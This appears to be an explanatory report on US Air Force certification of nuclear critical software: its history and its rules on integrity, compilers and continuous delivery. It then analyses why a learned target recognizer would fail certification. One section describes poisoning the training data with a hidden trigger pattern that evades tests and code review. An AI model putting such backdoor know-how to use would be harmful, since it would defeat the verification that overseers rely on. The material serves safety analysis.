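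Before units receive the software, verification must show that it is identical to the certified version. The weapon system then checks the software again at start-up. It may run only trusted programs, and the Air Force suggests establishing trust through a chain. A small component that an attacker cannot easily rewrite checks the next program before letting it run, and that program can check the one after it. The software must load and verify all its instructions and set-up files before it does anything else, then report the result to the crew. The system treats loading as failed until it receives a report that it succeeded.

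The developer must also fill any spare permanent memory with a pattern that the system can recognize and handle safely. Otherwise the unused space could hold leftover or hidden instructions, and a fault might make the processor run them.

While running, the software must not be able to change its own instructions or those of another program. The processor's memory hardware usually enforces this by making instructions read-only and blocking execution from areas where data can change. The program must also occupy the same memory locations each time it runs, so that its layout in the aircraft matches the one the verification team examined.

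If the weapon system detects an unauthorized change to the code during operation, it must go to a known safe state and stop passing on Critical Signals. A false alarm would interrupt the mission but would not make the weapon more dangerous, so the Air Force can use a sensitive detector.

### Why a new compiler reopens the checking

A developer can produce different software without changing the source code, because the weapon system runs machine code and a new compiler can translate the same source code differently.

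For example, after the prearm module sends the prearm signal, it must overwrite the memory that held the signal. Many compilers try to make programs faster by removing operations that seem to have no effect. If the program never reads that memory again, a compiler might remove the overwrite. The signal would then remain in memory, even though the source code would still contain the instruction and a reader would still approve it.

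A new processor can create safety problems even if the compiler works correctly. A slower processor might take too long to send a Safing Command. The cores of a multi-core processor generally share some memory, so two programs that were safe on separate chips could interfere with each other.

When a program moves to a different processor or changes its build tools, the US Air Force therefore asks for the same type of check the component would normally need. A module that needed cross-check analysis the first time needs it again, though the verification team should focus on the effects of the change. The Safety Center can disqualify a tool or its vendor on the basis of threat data, which could force a program to adopt a new compiler even if its manager didn't want to.

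A rebuild with the same tools is less of a concern. Developers often have to rebuild the nuclear critical software because they changed something else in the same package. The developer then does regression testing and should provide evidence that the nuclear critical part is identical to the certified version, possibly by comparing the intermediate files from the two builds.

These rules encourage programs to keep old tools. A developer who modifies certified software must use its original programming language unless the Safety Center agrees to another, and verification should show that tool versions are consistent from one release to the next. If current development standards are not feasible for old software, the developer may follow the standard under which it was first written. This limits how much changes at once, but somebody has to maintain the old tools and find programmers who know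 them.

### When the Air Force allows continuous delivery

Many software companies now use continuous delivery, sending users frequent updates after automated tests without separately approving each one. In 2022 the US Air Force added a mandatory attachment on this practice to its software manual. The Air Force doesn't object to developers using these methods internally, but it does object to putting the results straight into operational use, because that would bypass both the verification team and the certifying offices.

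The Air Force also argues that nobody can certify a piece of nuclear critical software in isolation. Two components may each be safe and still interact badly, especially if they share a processor or a region of memory. A team that approved small updates one by one could miss a danger that arose only when they were combined.

A program office therefore may not use continuous delivery for software that needs cross-check analysis or technical evaluation. It may use the method for other software in the same weapon system if the design meets these conditions:

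- The nuclear critical software has its own processor, or an operating system that strictly separates its memory.
- It accepts no data or commands from the frequently updated software.
- It sends out status information automatically and does not respond to requests. A request is itself an input, so answering one would give the outside software a way to influence it.
- The status information travels over a connection that physically works in one direction. A shared bus in which a controller manages the traffic does not qualify, because changes to the outside software could alter how the connection behaves.
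- Any Critical Signal that passes outside the nuclear critical software is encrypted, and the outside software cannot decrypt it.

Independent checkers stay involved even when a design meets the conditions. The first release goes through full certification, as does any later change to the nuclear critical software. The verification team reviews the design, the release process and the regression testing plan, and the Safety Center has to approve the release process. If both agree that the design meets the conditions, the center should let the program office update the remaining software regularly without certifying each update.

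Here the independent team approves a procedure for making changes, since it will not see most of the changes themselves. The program must run its regression tests automatically on every release, and they must also cover any hardware that the two kinds of software share, such as a network controller. If the tests take too long, the Air Force wants the program to spend more on running them rather than cut them.

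The Safety Center can also order a new check of the nuclear critical software even if nobody has changed it, because many individually harmless updates to the surrounding software might together create conditions that the original team never considered. The Air Force does not say how many updates should prompt a new check and leaves that decision to the center.

### Two small updates

A developer may want to reword a warning on a screen that shows maintenance crews whether a weapon system's computers are running normally. The screen has its own processor and receives status reports over a one-way connection. If the verification team and the Safety Center have already accepted the design and the release process, the developer can make the change, run the automatic regression tests and send the update to users without separate certification.

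Now suppose the developer wants to reword the warning that the prearm module sends to the crew when a precondition for prearming is missing. The edit is about the same size, but the module controls a Critical Signal, so the program manager has to submit an impact statement and agree on a plan with the certifying offices. The verification team's cross-check analysis has to cover the edited line and every component that interfaces with the module. The Safety Center, the commander of the Nuclear Weapons Center and the using command then have to approve the new version before units can install it.

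Most of the difference comes from earlier design decisions. If the designers had put the maintenance screen in the same unprotected memory as the prearm module, rewording its warning would also have required a cross-check analysis. Program offices have a practical reason, besides safety, to keep nuclear critical software small and separate, because every function they move out of it becomes easier to update. The Air Force encourages this by asking them to design systems so that the components affecting Critical Signals rarely need to change.

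The partition protects the signals, but a careless update could still mislead a crew that relied on a screen to tell them whether a weapon was safe, even if it sent nothing back to the weapon. The Air Force has stricter rules for the displays that aircraft crews use to monitor and control nuclear weapons. For example, the weapon's status must have a dedicated display or a fixed area of a larger one, and only a person may dismiss a warning about an abnormal condition. Such a display would probably not qualify for the lighter treatment.

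## How did the regime develop, and what does its record show?

The Air Force controlled who could change its launch software before it began having independent reviewers check that software. It began both practices on Minuteman, a family of land-based nuclear missiles it has operated since the 1960s, and later wrote similar practices into regulations for all its nuclear weapon systems. The rules are public, but the Air Force publishes very little about what its checks have found or cost.

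### Missile programs on tape

In *Software Validation Study* (1973), Brosius traced how engineers had developed and tested the Minuteman software. He worked for Autonetics, which built the missile's guidance system and wrote its onboard programs. The Air Force commissioned the study because it doubted that existing methods would be good enough for future systems. Brosius relied partly on his colleagues' memories because some of the work was undocumented.

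When development of Minuteman I began in 1957, the engineers who built each part of the guidance system also wrote its software. A group often decided on a requirement by itself and put it straight into the code. Programmers checked their work at their desks and then ran it on an actual system in the laboratory.

Autonetics delivered the programs on tape. The Air Force worried that these tapes governed the entire weapon system, so it decided to treat each operational tape as hardware. Changing a program would then require the same formal control as changing any other part of the missile. This was meant to guard against an unauthorized or inadvertent launch. Brosius thought that this decision influenced software development more than any other in the Minuteman program. Preparing the documents and waiting for approval added several months to development.

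The onboard computer on Minuteman II had about three times as much memory as its predecessor and took over much of the status checking and command processing that ground equipment had done. An agency other than Autonetics also began to verify the software on Minuteman II, at first only to a very limited extent, as extra protection against unauthorized or inadvertent launch and for flight safety. On Minuteman III, the Air Force extended outside verification to other aspects of the software, and it became established practice.

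Minuteman III also put these controls under schedule pressure, and it more than doubled the number of people, organizations and computer programs involved. To keep up, the Air Force and its contractors created "prototype" and "interim operational" tapes, for which they simplified or dropped some of the paperwork. Brosius insisted that this did not lower the technical standard of the tapes, but he reported that contractors who had received validated tapes on Minuteman II now had to work with early versions that contained deficiencies.

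### An early attempt at independence

Autonetics also did its own testing, which the programmers planned at first. They judged a program partly by how long it had been running at the test site, and considered it ready after it had passed the whole procedure once. The company later set up a separate verification unit, but its staff were inexperienced and relied heavily on the programmers. Autonetics disbanded the unit in mid-1970, when work and funding declined.

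For a revision of the Minuteman III ground program in 1971 and 1972, systems engineers planned the tests and judged the results. They were more independent than their predecessors because they did not know the details of the programmers' earlier tests. But they worked in the same software organization, used the same test equipment and consulted the programmers about the code. They also wrote the requirements they tested against after the programmers had written the software. A flaw in the program could therefore be carried into the requirements, and the tests could miss it.

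Brosius called the company's program testing "marginally adequate for even current needs". He blamed the lack of stated objectives and formal procedures, and warned that future programs might not be able to rely on tests of the whole weapon system to make up for weak program testing. His criticism is more credible because he was judging his own employer.

He also said that Autonetics brought in separate testers partly to save time, since they could plan their work while programmers were still writing the code. Some people at the company thought that independence would be useful in itself.

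### From regulations to a software manual

The way nuclear weapons receive commands also changed. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design and Evaluation Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994) distinguished two ways of controlling critical functions. Older weapons used energy control, in which a function needed a strong electrical signal and safety depended on blocking that signal until the crew wanted it. Newer systems increasingly used information control, in which a function needed a uniquely coded message and safety depended on nothing producing that code by accident.

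With energy control, engineers could protect a weapon largely by isolating its wires. Information control, such as the prearm signal described earlier, also required them to account for any program that could store, assemble or alter the code.

The main texts followed in this order:

| Date | Air Force text or event | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| August 1987 | Regulation 122-9 | Cross-check analysis and certification of software |
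| December 1988 | Regulation 122-3 | The nuclear safety certification program |
| May 1990 | Regulation 122-10 | Design and evaluation criteria for whole weapon systems |
| January to April 1994 | Manual 91-118, Instructions 91-103 and 91-107 | Replacements for all three regulations |
| June 2012 | Manual 91-119 | An edition of the separate software manual |
| March 2020 | Manual 91-119 | The current edition |
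| August 2022 | Change 1 to the manual | Amendments, including the rules on continuous delivery |
| June 2025 | Rewrite workshop | A planned new edition |

The 1994 texts already contained much of today's procedure. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Safety Certification Program* (1994), the command responsible for engineering a weapon system had to provide a cross-check analysis of critical software. It also had to send the safety agency an impact statement at least 45 days before requesting bids for a modification, a deadline that is still in the current instruction. The agency then had 30 days to accept or reject the proposed approach. The command had to submit its final evidence 60 days before it needed the certification.

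The engineering command also chose the organization to carry out independent reviews, subject to the safety agency's approval. Program offices still pick their own verification teams, so the risk of a lenient reviewer has existed for at least three decades.

The 1994 rules covered software much more briefly than the current ones do. About three of the design manual's 52 pages were design rules for "automata and software", and about one more page covered how to evaluate them. The current software manual is 60 pages long. Page counts are a crude measure, but the newer manual also covers problems that were less pressing in 1994, such as programmable chips and the security of files in transit.

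The US Air Force also relaxed some requirements as it added others. In 2022 it introduced rules on integrity checking and navigation validation, and put more emphasis on the Safing Command as a Critical Signal. Its 1994 list of critical functions, which ran from authorization to targeting, had not included making a weapon safe. In 2022 it also simplified its rule on moving data in flash memory, dropped a requirement to zeroize (overwrite sensitive data with zeros) and listed more ways for developers to comply.

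Similar ideas spread beyond nuclear weapons. Brown's *Software Systems Safety Design Guidelines and Recommendations* (1989) compiled advice for the Navy on any software that could hurt people. Brown credited Major Bruce Bonnett, formerly of the Air Force Inspection and Safety Center, with founding the working group of the three armed services that had led to much of the report.

Several of Brown's recommendations, such as those on bit patterns, unused code and spare memory, closely resemble the Air Force's nuclear rules. Brown was thinking of cases such as a radiation therapy machine that gave patients lethal overdoses and a robot that killed a factory worker. He warned that following the guidelines would not by itself make a system safe.

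### What happened to the 2025 rewrite?

The Safety Center held its workshop on a new software manual at Kirtland Air Force Base. According to *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (U.S. Air Force, 2025), the rewrite was under way on June 4, 2025, and the Air Force expected to publish it later that year. In July 2026, the Air Force's publications website still carried the 2022 text. The Air Force does not appear to have published a draft or a list of changes, so the public cannot yet tell which requirements the new edition would tighten or relax.

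Segura reported that the service's general aims were to keep up with emerging technology, cybersecurity requirements and changing Defense Department standards, and to give commanders the information and authority to make informed decisions. Colonel Andrew Lazar, who led the Weapons Safety Division, said the best feedback came from the program offices, because they have to apply the rules.

Program offices know which requirements are unclear or needlessly expensive, so Lazar had good reason to consult them. But they also have schedules to meet, and they see the cost of a requirement more directly than the accident it might prevent. The published text will show whether the Safety Center used their advice to remove unnecessary work or to accept more risk.

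At a minimum, the manual needs new references. It cites a Defense Department directive as the source of the four surety standards, but the department issued its surety policy as an instruction in December 2024. The Air Force has already updated its parent policy, the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), to cite the instruction. That five-page policy contains no software rules, so its publication in January 2026 did not change the requirements for developers.

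### What have the checks caught and missed?

There appear to be no public figures on how many defects cross-check analysis has found or missed, and no public record of whether it has ever uncovered sabotage. The Air Force should have much of this information in its teams' discrepancy reports, but those reports could reveal weaknesses in a weapon system, so it has reasons to keep them secret.

The Minuteman study is the closest thing to public evidence, but it covers testing at Autonetics, not the outside agency's work. Brosius listed about 40 significant changes, problems and additions from the development of Minuteman III and examined 13 in detail. He chose some of these because they were program errors that the company's verification had missed. His sample shows that errors got through, but it can't be used to calculate a miss rate because he picked the cases for their importance.

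The United States has never had an accidental nuclear detonation or, as far as the public knows, an unauthorized launch of a nuclear missile. That record is reassuring, but it is little evidence of whether the software meets the U.S. Air Force's own standard. That standard, *Design, Evaluation, Troubleshooting, and Maintenance Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994), required designers to keep the probability of inadvertent prearming below one in a million per delivery vehicle over the system's lifetime. The limit on the probability that a ground-launched missile would inadvertently carry out its launch sequence was one in a trillion per missile.

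If 1,000 missiles had served out their lives without such a launch, a statistician could say with 95 percent confidence only that the probability was below about three in 1,000 per missile. The same record would be quite likely even if the true probability were a hundred million times the permitted one.

Testing cannot close this gap either. Engineers would need about three trillion independent trials without a failure to support a limit of one in a trillion with the same confidence. At one trial per second, this would take around 95,000 years. The Air Force therefore has to rely on calculation, redundant safeguards and people who understand the design. The calculation is especially hard for software, because a program doesn't wear out at a measurable rate as a switch does. A software flaw causes a failure every time its triggering conditions occur, and it is difficult to know how often they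 will.

### Do separate people make separate mistakes?

The Air Force separates the verification team from the developer partly so that the two will not share blind spots. Some engineers had proposed a related safeguard, which was to write several versions of a critical program independently, run them all and take a majority vote. Calculations of the benefit often assumed that one version's failure would not make another's more likely. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a well-known experiment on that assumption.

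Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before it could enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all the versions on one million randomly generated inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

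Six of the 27 versions never failed, and even the worst gave a wrong answer on fewer than 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, at the rates observed for each, this would have happened on about 126. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared failures came from similar reasoning mistakes. For example, several programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. These comparisons look mathematically equivalent, but they can give different answers when a computer rounds the numbers.

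Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are difficult, and that each program fails on a random tenth of these and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

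The experiment led to a long dispute. Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of multiple versions, and his colleagues objected that the problem was small and that the students had not followed a disciplined enough development process. They argued that more careful specification and testing would have removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence, and had not claimed that multiple versions were useless. The critics reasonably questioned how far the numbers apply to professional software. But an engineer who wants to multiply failure probabilities together still has to show that the failures are independent, and keeping the teams apart is not enough to show that.

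The Air Force's verification team doesn't write a second program, so the experiment didn't measure how well such a team finds errors. The experiment's lesson about shared misunderstandings still applies, because the developer and the verification team work from the same certification plan and could both miss a hazard that the plan omits. The verification team's separate requirements and tools reduce this risk but cannot remove it. The experiment gives no reason to doubt that independence also protects against conflicts of interest and sabotage.

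### Is slowness a cost or the point?

Nobody appears to have published what nuclear certification costs across the Air Force or how much time it adds to a typical program. The several months added on Minuteman I came from formal control of tapes, before independent verification existed. The 30-day and 60-day periods in the 1994 instruction were administrative lead times and did not include the time needed to produce the evidence.

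Recent nuclear programs don't provide a clear measure either. The F-35A fighter completed its certification to carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb in October 2023, a few months before the date the United States had promised its NATO allies. The bomb had run late, largely because officials doubted that some of its capacitors would last its full service life. Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III missile, exceeded its budget so badly that the Defense Department had to review the program in 2024. The department attributed most of the cost growth to the launch facilities and the work of converting them.

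These cases give little support to the idea that nuclear certification is the main cause of delays in modernization. Certification could still be expensive. A program can spend years on certification work that doesn't delay it because something else is even later, and the overall budget may not show the cost of that work separately.

Program offices still have reason to complain, since even a new compiler can mean repeating an expensive analysis. Lazar promised to help them comply "without slowing you down", which suggests the Safety Center takes the complaint seriously.

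In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson criticizes Agile and similar methods, in which developers build software in short cycles, for starting design before anyone has specified the requirements. Advocates of these methods argue that people often have to build something before they know what they need, which Leveson calls "patently false" for safety-critical software. She cites the Space Shuttle's software as an example of careful analysis done in advance.

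Her argument justifies the time engineers spend working out what the software must never do, but not every week that a finished document waits for a signature. The Air Force could shorten the wait without weakening the analysis, for example by hiring more reviewers. Shortening the analysis would also speed up the program, but the Safety Center would know less about the software it was approving.

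Nuclear programs can avoid some delay by starting the checks sooner. Brown argued that safety requirements have little impact on a schedule if a program introduces them early, and Autonetics found that it could prepare tests while its programmers were still coding. The 1994 instruction similarly advised commands to submit their plans before the system design review. However, a late change to nuclear critical software will still have to wait for its own analysis.

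## Which nuclear software requirements would a learned model fail?

A learned model would fail the requirements that let a reviewer conclude that software does only what it should. The Air Force's checks suit software that one programmer wrote for a particular job and another can read, and a learned model is not that kind of software. It could still comply with most of the rules that protect a file from tampering. It would also pass several other checks, but passing them would give the Safety Center little reason for confidence.

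### A recognizer that confirms the target

Suppose a bomber photographs the ground near its target and feeds the picture to a learned model. The picture has 128 by 128 pixels, each a shade of grey from 0 to 255. The model has one million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and produces a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the scene matches the target. If the score is above 0.99, a few lines of ordinary code confirm the location, and the weapon system may then enable the fuze.

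The model could not ready the weapon alone, because the crew would still have to prearm and release it. But a false match by the model could let the fuze work over the wrong place. Confirming the target's location is part of Navigation Validation, one of the Critical Signals, so the US Air Force would want a cross-check analysis of the model.

The verification team would have to check the weights as well as the code. The US Air Force counts parameters and data files as software when they affect a weapon's operation, so a program office could not treat new weights as only a data change. The Air Force is more lenient with certain numbers. For example, an update to test equipment does not need technical evaluation if it only changes the constants that set a test's limits. An engineer can explain what each of those constants does, such as setting the highest voltage that counts as a pass, but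 nobody can do this for a typical weight.

One civil aviation project has taken a similar view of the weights. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes an effort to run a learned model that estimates how heavy a helicopter is. The project's engineers class the trained weights as a Parameter Data Item, aviation's term for data that change how software behaves without changing its code. They protect the weights with a checksum, a short number computed from the file that almost always changes if the file does.

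The current nuclear software manual does not mention machine learning, neural networks or AI. The new edition that the U.S. Air Force planned in 2025 could fill the gap. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, AI is already entering nuclear systems without the safety and security frameworks in place to manage the consequences. Until the Air Force publishes new rules, a program office would have to apply the existing ones to the recognizer.

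### The recognizer against the manual

In the table below, "in form only" means that the recognizer would pass a check that says little about whether it is safe.

| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The software cannot modify its own instructions | Meets | Nothing changes the model after training stops, and the processor can make the weights read-only |
| Units receive only the certified version | Meets | The weights are a fixed file that the verification team can compare bit for bit |
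| The system verifies every file before running it | Meets | A digital signature protects a weights file like any other file |
| The code is in Ada, C or C++ | Meets | Developers can generate C code to run the model |
| Tests run every statement | In form only | Every image runs the same arithmetic |
| A rebuilt copy matches the developer's file | In form only | The rebuild copies the weights without checking where they came from |
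| The software checks incoming data for valid values | In form only | Every combination of pixel values is a valid image |
| An error in two bits cannot produce another valid signal | In form only | The final "confirm" command can comply, but the network's internal numbers cannot |
| The verification team searches for sabotage | In form only | The team can write tests for sabotage, but it has no readable code in which to find a hidden condition |
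| Auditors can read and understand the source code | Fails | A list of weights does not explain what the model does |
| Each requirement traces to the smallest unit of software | Fails | No weight implements a particular requirement |
| The lowest-level components for a Critical Signal have a single purpose | Fails | The same weights contribute to the score for every image |
| The software detects faults that affect a Critical Signal | Fails | A wrong match looks the same to the software as a right one |
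| The system performs authorized functions "and nothing else" | Fails | The team can neither try every image nor reason about all of them |

The manual uses "should" for the readable source code requirement, so a program office might try to argue that it need not comply. The recognizer would still fail four mandatory requirements.

The program office could apply for deviations, but it would need one for almost every requirement that helps the Safety Center judge the software. It would also have to rate the likelihood of the risk that each deviation creates. It probably could not do this convincingly, because it would lack the evidence that normally supports such a rating.

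### What a frozen model can satisfy

The recognizer does well on rules about files because a frozen model, meaning one that is no longer in training, is a fixed list of numbers. The Air Force wants programs to keep constants in memory that nobody can write to or execute, and a frozen model's weights can be stored this way. A model that continued to train in service would soon differ from the version that was certified.

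A network is easier to certify than ordinary code in one respect, its running time. A program that cancels a Critical Signal must respond in time under the worst possible conditions, and the worst case is often hard to find in a program with many branches and loops. The recognizer does about the same amount of arithmetic for every photograph, so its running time should be fairly predictable.

Larger models would also have trouble with the hardware rules. The US Air Force bars general-purpose computers from any component that can affect a Critical Signal. Companies usually run chatbots on general-purpose servers, so the rule would exclude chatbots as they operate today, whatever a reviewer could learn about their weights.

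With fixed weights and a fixed order of arithmetic, the recognizer will give the same photograph the same score every time. The order matters because computers round as they add, so a chip that adds numbers in a varying order can change the last few digits, though designers can prevent this. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) makes the common objection that learned models give different answers to the same question, whereas aviation rules assume that the same input always produces the same output. That objection applies to a chatbot that picks its words partly at random, but not to the recognizer. Designers still can't predict the recognizer's score for a new photograph without running the model.

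### Passing without learning anything

Statement coverage can expose a hidden condition in ordinary code because different inputs take different paths through it. A neural network runs the same code for every image. In each layer, it multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the result.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) tests machine learning against DO-178C, the main civil standard for airborne software, one objective at a time. It cites an earlier experiment in which a single randomly chosen input achieved 100 percent code coverage. A developer could therefore meet the standard's code coverage objectives, but this would be mostly meaningless for a learned model.

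Aviation has a stricter measure for critical software, called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome. How hard this is for a network depends on the function that each neuron (one of the network's small calculating units) applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. If the function is a smooth curve, the code contains no decisions and full coverage is trivial. If the function replaces negative numbers with zero, every neuron contains a decision, and *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes full coverage as intractable.

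Even full coverage of the neurons would show less than full coverage of ordinary code. A programmer writes a condition to separate cases that matter, such as whether the crew has given consent, but nobody chooses what makes a particular neuron produce zero. Researchers can investigate this after training, but designers cannot give the neuron a meaning in advance and then test whether the trained neuron has that meaning.

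The check on incoming data has a similar weakness. The US Air Force requires software to validate messages from uncertified equipment, down to the individual bits. This works for a message with a defined format, because most damaged versions are invalid. For the recognizer, the check would catch a photograph of the wrong size, but it would accept random noise, a picture of a cloud, or a photograph that an enemy had altered to produce a high score.

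The verification team could also rebuild the recognizer from its source code, add the weights file and get an exact match with the developer's copy. But the match would only show that both organizations have the same weights. Repeating the training would be a separate and much harder check.

### Why reading the weights is not code review

The problem appears in a very small network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two neurons. The first neuron computes *a* − *b* and the second computes *b* − *a*, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the sum of the two neurons' results.

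This network calculates the size of the difference between *a* and *b*. It has six weights, each 1 or −1, which produce this result only in combination. Changing the last weight from 1 to −1 makes the output *a* − *b*, which can be negative. A reviewer who looked at that weight alone could not tell whether 1 or −1 was correct.

Different weights can also produce the same behaviour. If someone doubles both weights going into the first neuron and halves the one coming out, the output stays the same. A reviewer therefore can't conclude that two models behave differently just because the numbers in their weights files differ.

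Anyone who knows some algebra can work out what a network with six weights does. A reviewer who spent one second on each weight of a million-weight image recognizer would finish in about seven working weeks and still not know which photographs it accepts. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) argue in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* that trained parameters are at least as important as the code that processes them, and that people cannot directly understand the parameters mathematically. They worked for Xwing, a company that wanted to certify such systems, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

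The same problem prevents the developer from tracing requirements. The US Air Force wants the developer to trace each safety requirement down to the smallest unit of software, typically a function or procedure. The recognizer might have to reject a photograph of the wrong town, but no function does this. The model relies on a million weights that training adjusted together until it gave good answers on its examples. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* quotes a European aviation study's description of the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

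The helicopter project has a practical way around part of this. Its engineers treat the values of the weights as low-level requirements, so each weight must have the value that training gave it, and the developer can show that the software meets this requirement exactly. This proves that the aircraft runs the model the engineers trained, but it does not prove that those weights are the right ones, which is what tracing requirements was meant to do.

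The aviation industry has accepted that machine learning needs its own standard. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a joint American and European group has been writing one, ED-324/ARP6983, which builds on the existing software and hardware standards. Under it, developers first design and validate the model, then implement it and verify it on the target hardware. The nuclear manual has no rules for the first stage, but much of it would carry over to the second.

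The recognizer as a whole has a single purpose, confirming the target, so it complies with the wording of the rule on single-purpose components. But its million interdependent weights do not give a reviewer a short piece of code to account for line by line.

### Why nobody can show "and nothing else"

A fast computer could try every command word for the prearm module, but not every photograph for the recognizer. A photograph contains 131,072 bits, so the number of possible photographs has more than 39,000 digits. Almost all would look like noise, but even the realistic ones are far too numerous to try, because the same place looks different in snow, at dusk, through smoke or after a new building goes up.

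More computing power would not solve this, because the team would also need to know the right answer for each photograph. The prearm module's specification gives the right answer for every command word, but no comparable specification exists for photographs, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show the target. If somebody could, programmers could put the rule into ordinary code and would have little reason to use a learned model.

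Mathematical proof is an alternative to trying every input, and it has worked for some small networks. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes how Katz and colleagues proved exact safety properties for a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. But it reports that the underlying problem is NP-complete, so the time needed for an exact proof can grow extremely fast in the worst case. It puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, though approximate methods might raise that limit.

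The collision network is also easier to write rules for than the recognizer, because its inputs are a few meaningful numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. An engineer can specify what it should advise when that aircraft is far away. A solver could perhaps prove that the recognizer's answer will not change if every pixel becomes slightly brighter, but not that the recognizer accepts only the target, because nobody can state that property in terms of pixels.

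Sabotage makes the problem worse. If someone added a few hundred pictures to the training data, each with the same unusual pattern on a roof and each labeled as a match, the finished recognizer might give a high score to any photograph containing that pattern and behave normally otherwise. The training program and the code in the aircraft would be clean, tests would achieve full coverage, and the rebuilt file would match the original. Unlike the condition hidden in the prearm module, this sabotage would leave no line of code for someone to find.

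The weapon system can be equally unable to detect an ordinary mistake. The US Air Force requires software to detect faults that affect Critical Signals, whether they come from hardware, a defect or an attack. When the recognizer accepts the wrong town, the processor has carried out every instruction correctly and has no error to report. The manual asks developers to set a maximum rate for transient and recoverable faults, but this doesn't support a statistical argument for tolerating such mistakes, because software cannot recover from a mistake it cannot detect.

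### What is the source code of a model?

Source code normally serves three purposes. People write it to express what they want, reviewers read it to learn what the program does, and a compiler turns it into the file that runs. No single part of a learned model serves all three.

| Candidate | What a reviewer can learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training program | How the computer adjusts the weights | What the model will recognize, since the same program could train it to recognize ships or cats |
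| Training data | Which examples the developer wanted the model to match | How the model will treat photographs that are not among the examples |
| Weights | The exact score for any photograph, if the reviewer runs the model | Which photographs will get a high score, unless the reviewer tries them |

The training data and training program look most like source code, because they produce the weights much as source code and a compiler produce machine code. The US Air Force applies its manual to anything that a tool automatically translates "from a design language to an operational format", and training comes close to this description. However, a compiler is supposed to preserve what the programmer wrote, while a trained model also responds to inputs that were not in its training data, and its responses may surprise the people who chose that data.

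Aviation researchers have not settled on one answer either. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* treats the training process and the weights as the source code. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* places the model a level higher, among the detailed requirements that the code must implement. Under the second approach, developers cannot meet the DO-178C requirement to show that their tests cover those detailed requirements.

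The choice matters because the nuclear manual does not define source code. A program office could claim that the source code is just the short C program that runs the recognizer, which auditors could read in an afternoon, and that the weights are constants. The requirement that the *system* do nothing unauthorized would defeat this argument, since it applies whatever the program office calls the weights. The most cautious reading would treat all three candidates as source code, because tampering with any of them could change what the model does.

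### Training data, published models and anonymous buying

Many developers download a published model and fine-tune it with their own examples instead of training one from scratch. The US Air Force forbids developers to use open-source or commercial software unless its source code is available and they have fully reviewed it to the level certification requires.

Under this rule, the status of a published model depends on what counts as its source. If the source is the weights, it is available, but nobody can usefully review it. If the source is the training data, it is often unavailable, because many organizations publish the weights but keep the data private.

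Where the data are available, the work of reviewing them depends on the size of the model. One person could look at a million labelled photographs for five seconds each in about 35 working weeks, so a small team could plausibly review the recognizer's training set. The largest language models train on trillions of words. At 250 words a minute, one person reading without stopping would need about 76,000 years to read ten trillion. Even a full review would mostly find bad labels and visible tampering, so the team would still not know how the model treats new inputs.

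The manual has an exception for real-time operating systems, which schedule tasks on a weapon's processor. Developers do not have to analyse a mature one down to the source code. To count as mature, it must, among other things, have been on the market for at least five years, and its maker must have updated the core of its scheduler less than twice a year on average. The Air Force is evidently willing to accept a long public record in place of reading the code for at least one kind of program. Few published models would qualify under a similar rule, because developers tend to replace them long before they are five years old.

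The rule on buying compilers anonymously would also work poorly for models. A developer can easily download training software or a published model anonymously, but training data are harder to buy that way. An order for thousands of photographs of missile silos would reveal the buyer's purpose even if it concealed the buyer's name.

Anonymity also protects less against tampered data than against a tampered compiler. A compiler that inserted hidden instructions into every customer's software would run a serious risk of discovery. A hidden trigger in a widely used model or image dataset would be harder to notice because it would do nothing until the right pattern appeared. A saboteur could therefore put it in every copy, without needing to know which one the Air Force had taken.

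A newer Pentagon rule partly covers this. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026 requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These records become part of the evidence for the software, much like a list of its components. They would help an investigator find which programs had used a suspect dataset, but recording a dataset is much easier than reviewing it.

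That instruction concerns AI tools that write code, which raise a different problem from a model inside the aircraft. It requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. If a language model wrote the prearm module in plain C, the verification team could check it like any other code, and the language model would never be on the aircraft.

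## What could take the place of reading the code?

Since nobody can work out what a large model will do by reading its weights, a verification team would need other evidence. It could test the model many times, prove mathematical facts about it, search it for planted behaviour, or examine how the developer trained it. Researchers have made progress on all four, mostly for civilian uses, and their results show roughly how far the Safety Center could rely on each.

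### How many clean trials are enough?

The recognizer from the previous section confirms the target when a photograph scores above 0.99. Suppose it wrongly confirms an unknown fraction p of the photographs that do not show the target. If the team tests it on n of these photographs, drawn at random from the ones it would process in service, the probability that it makes no mistakes is (1 − p)ⁿ.

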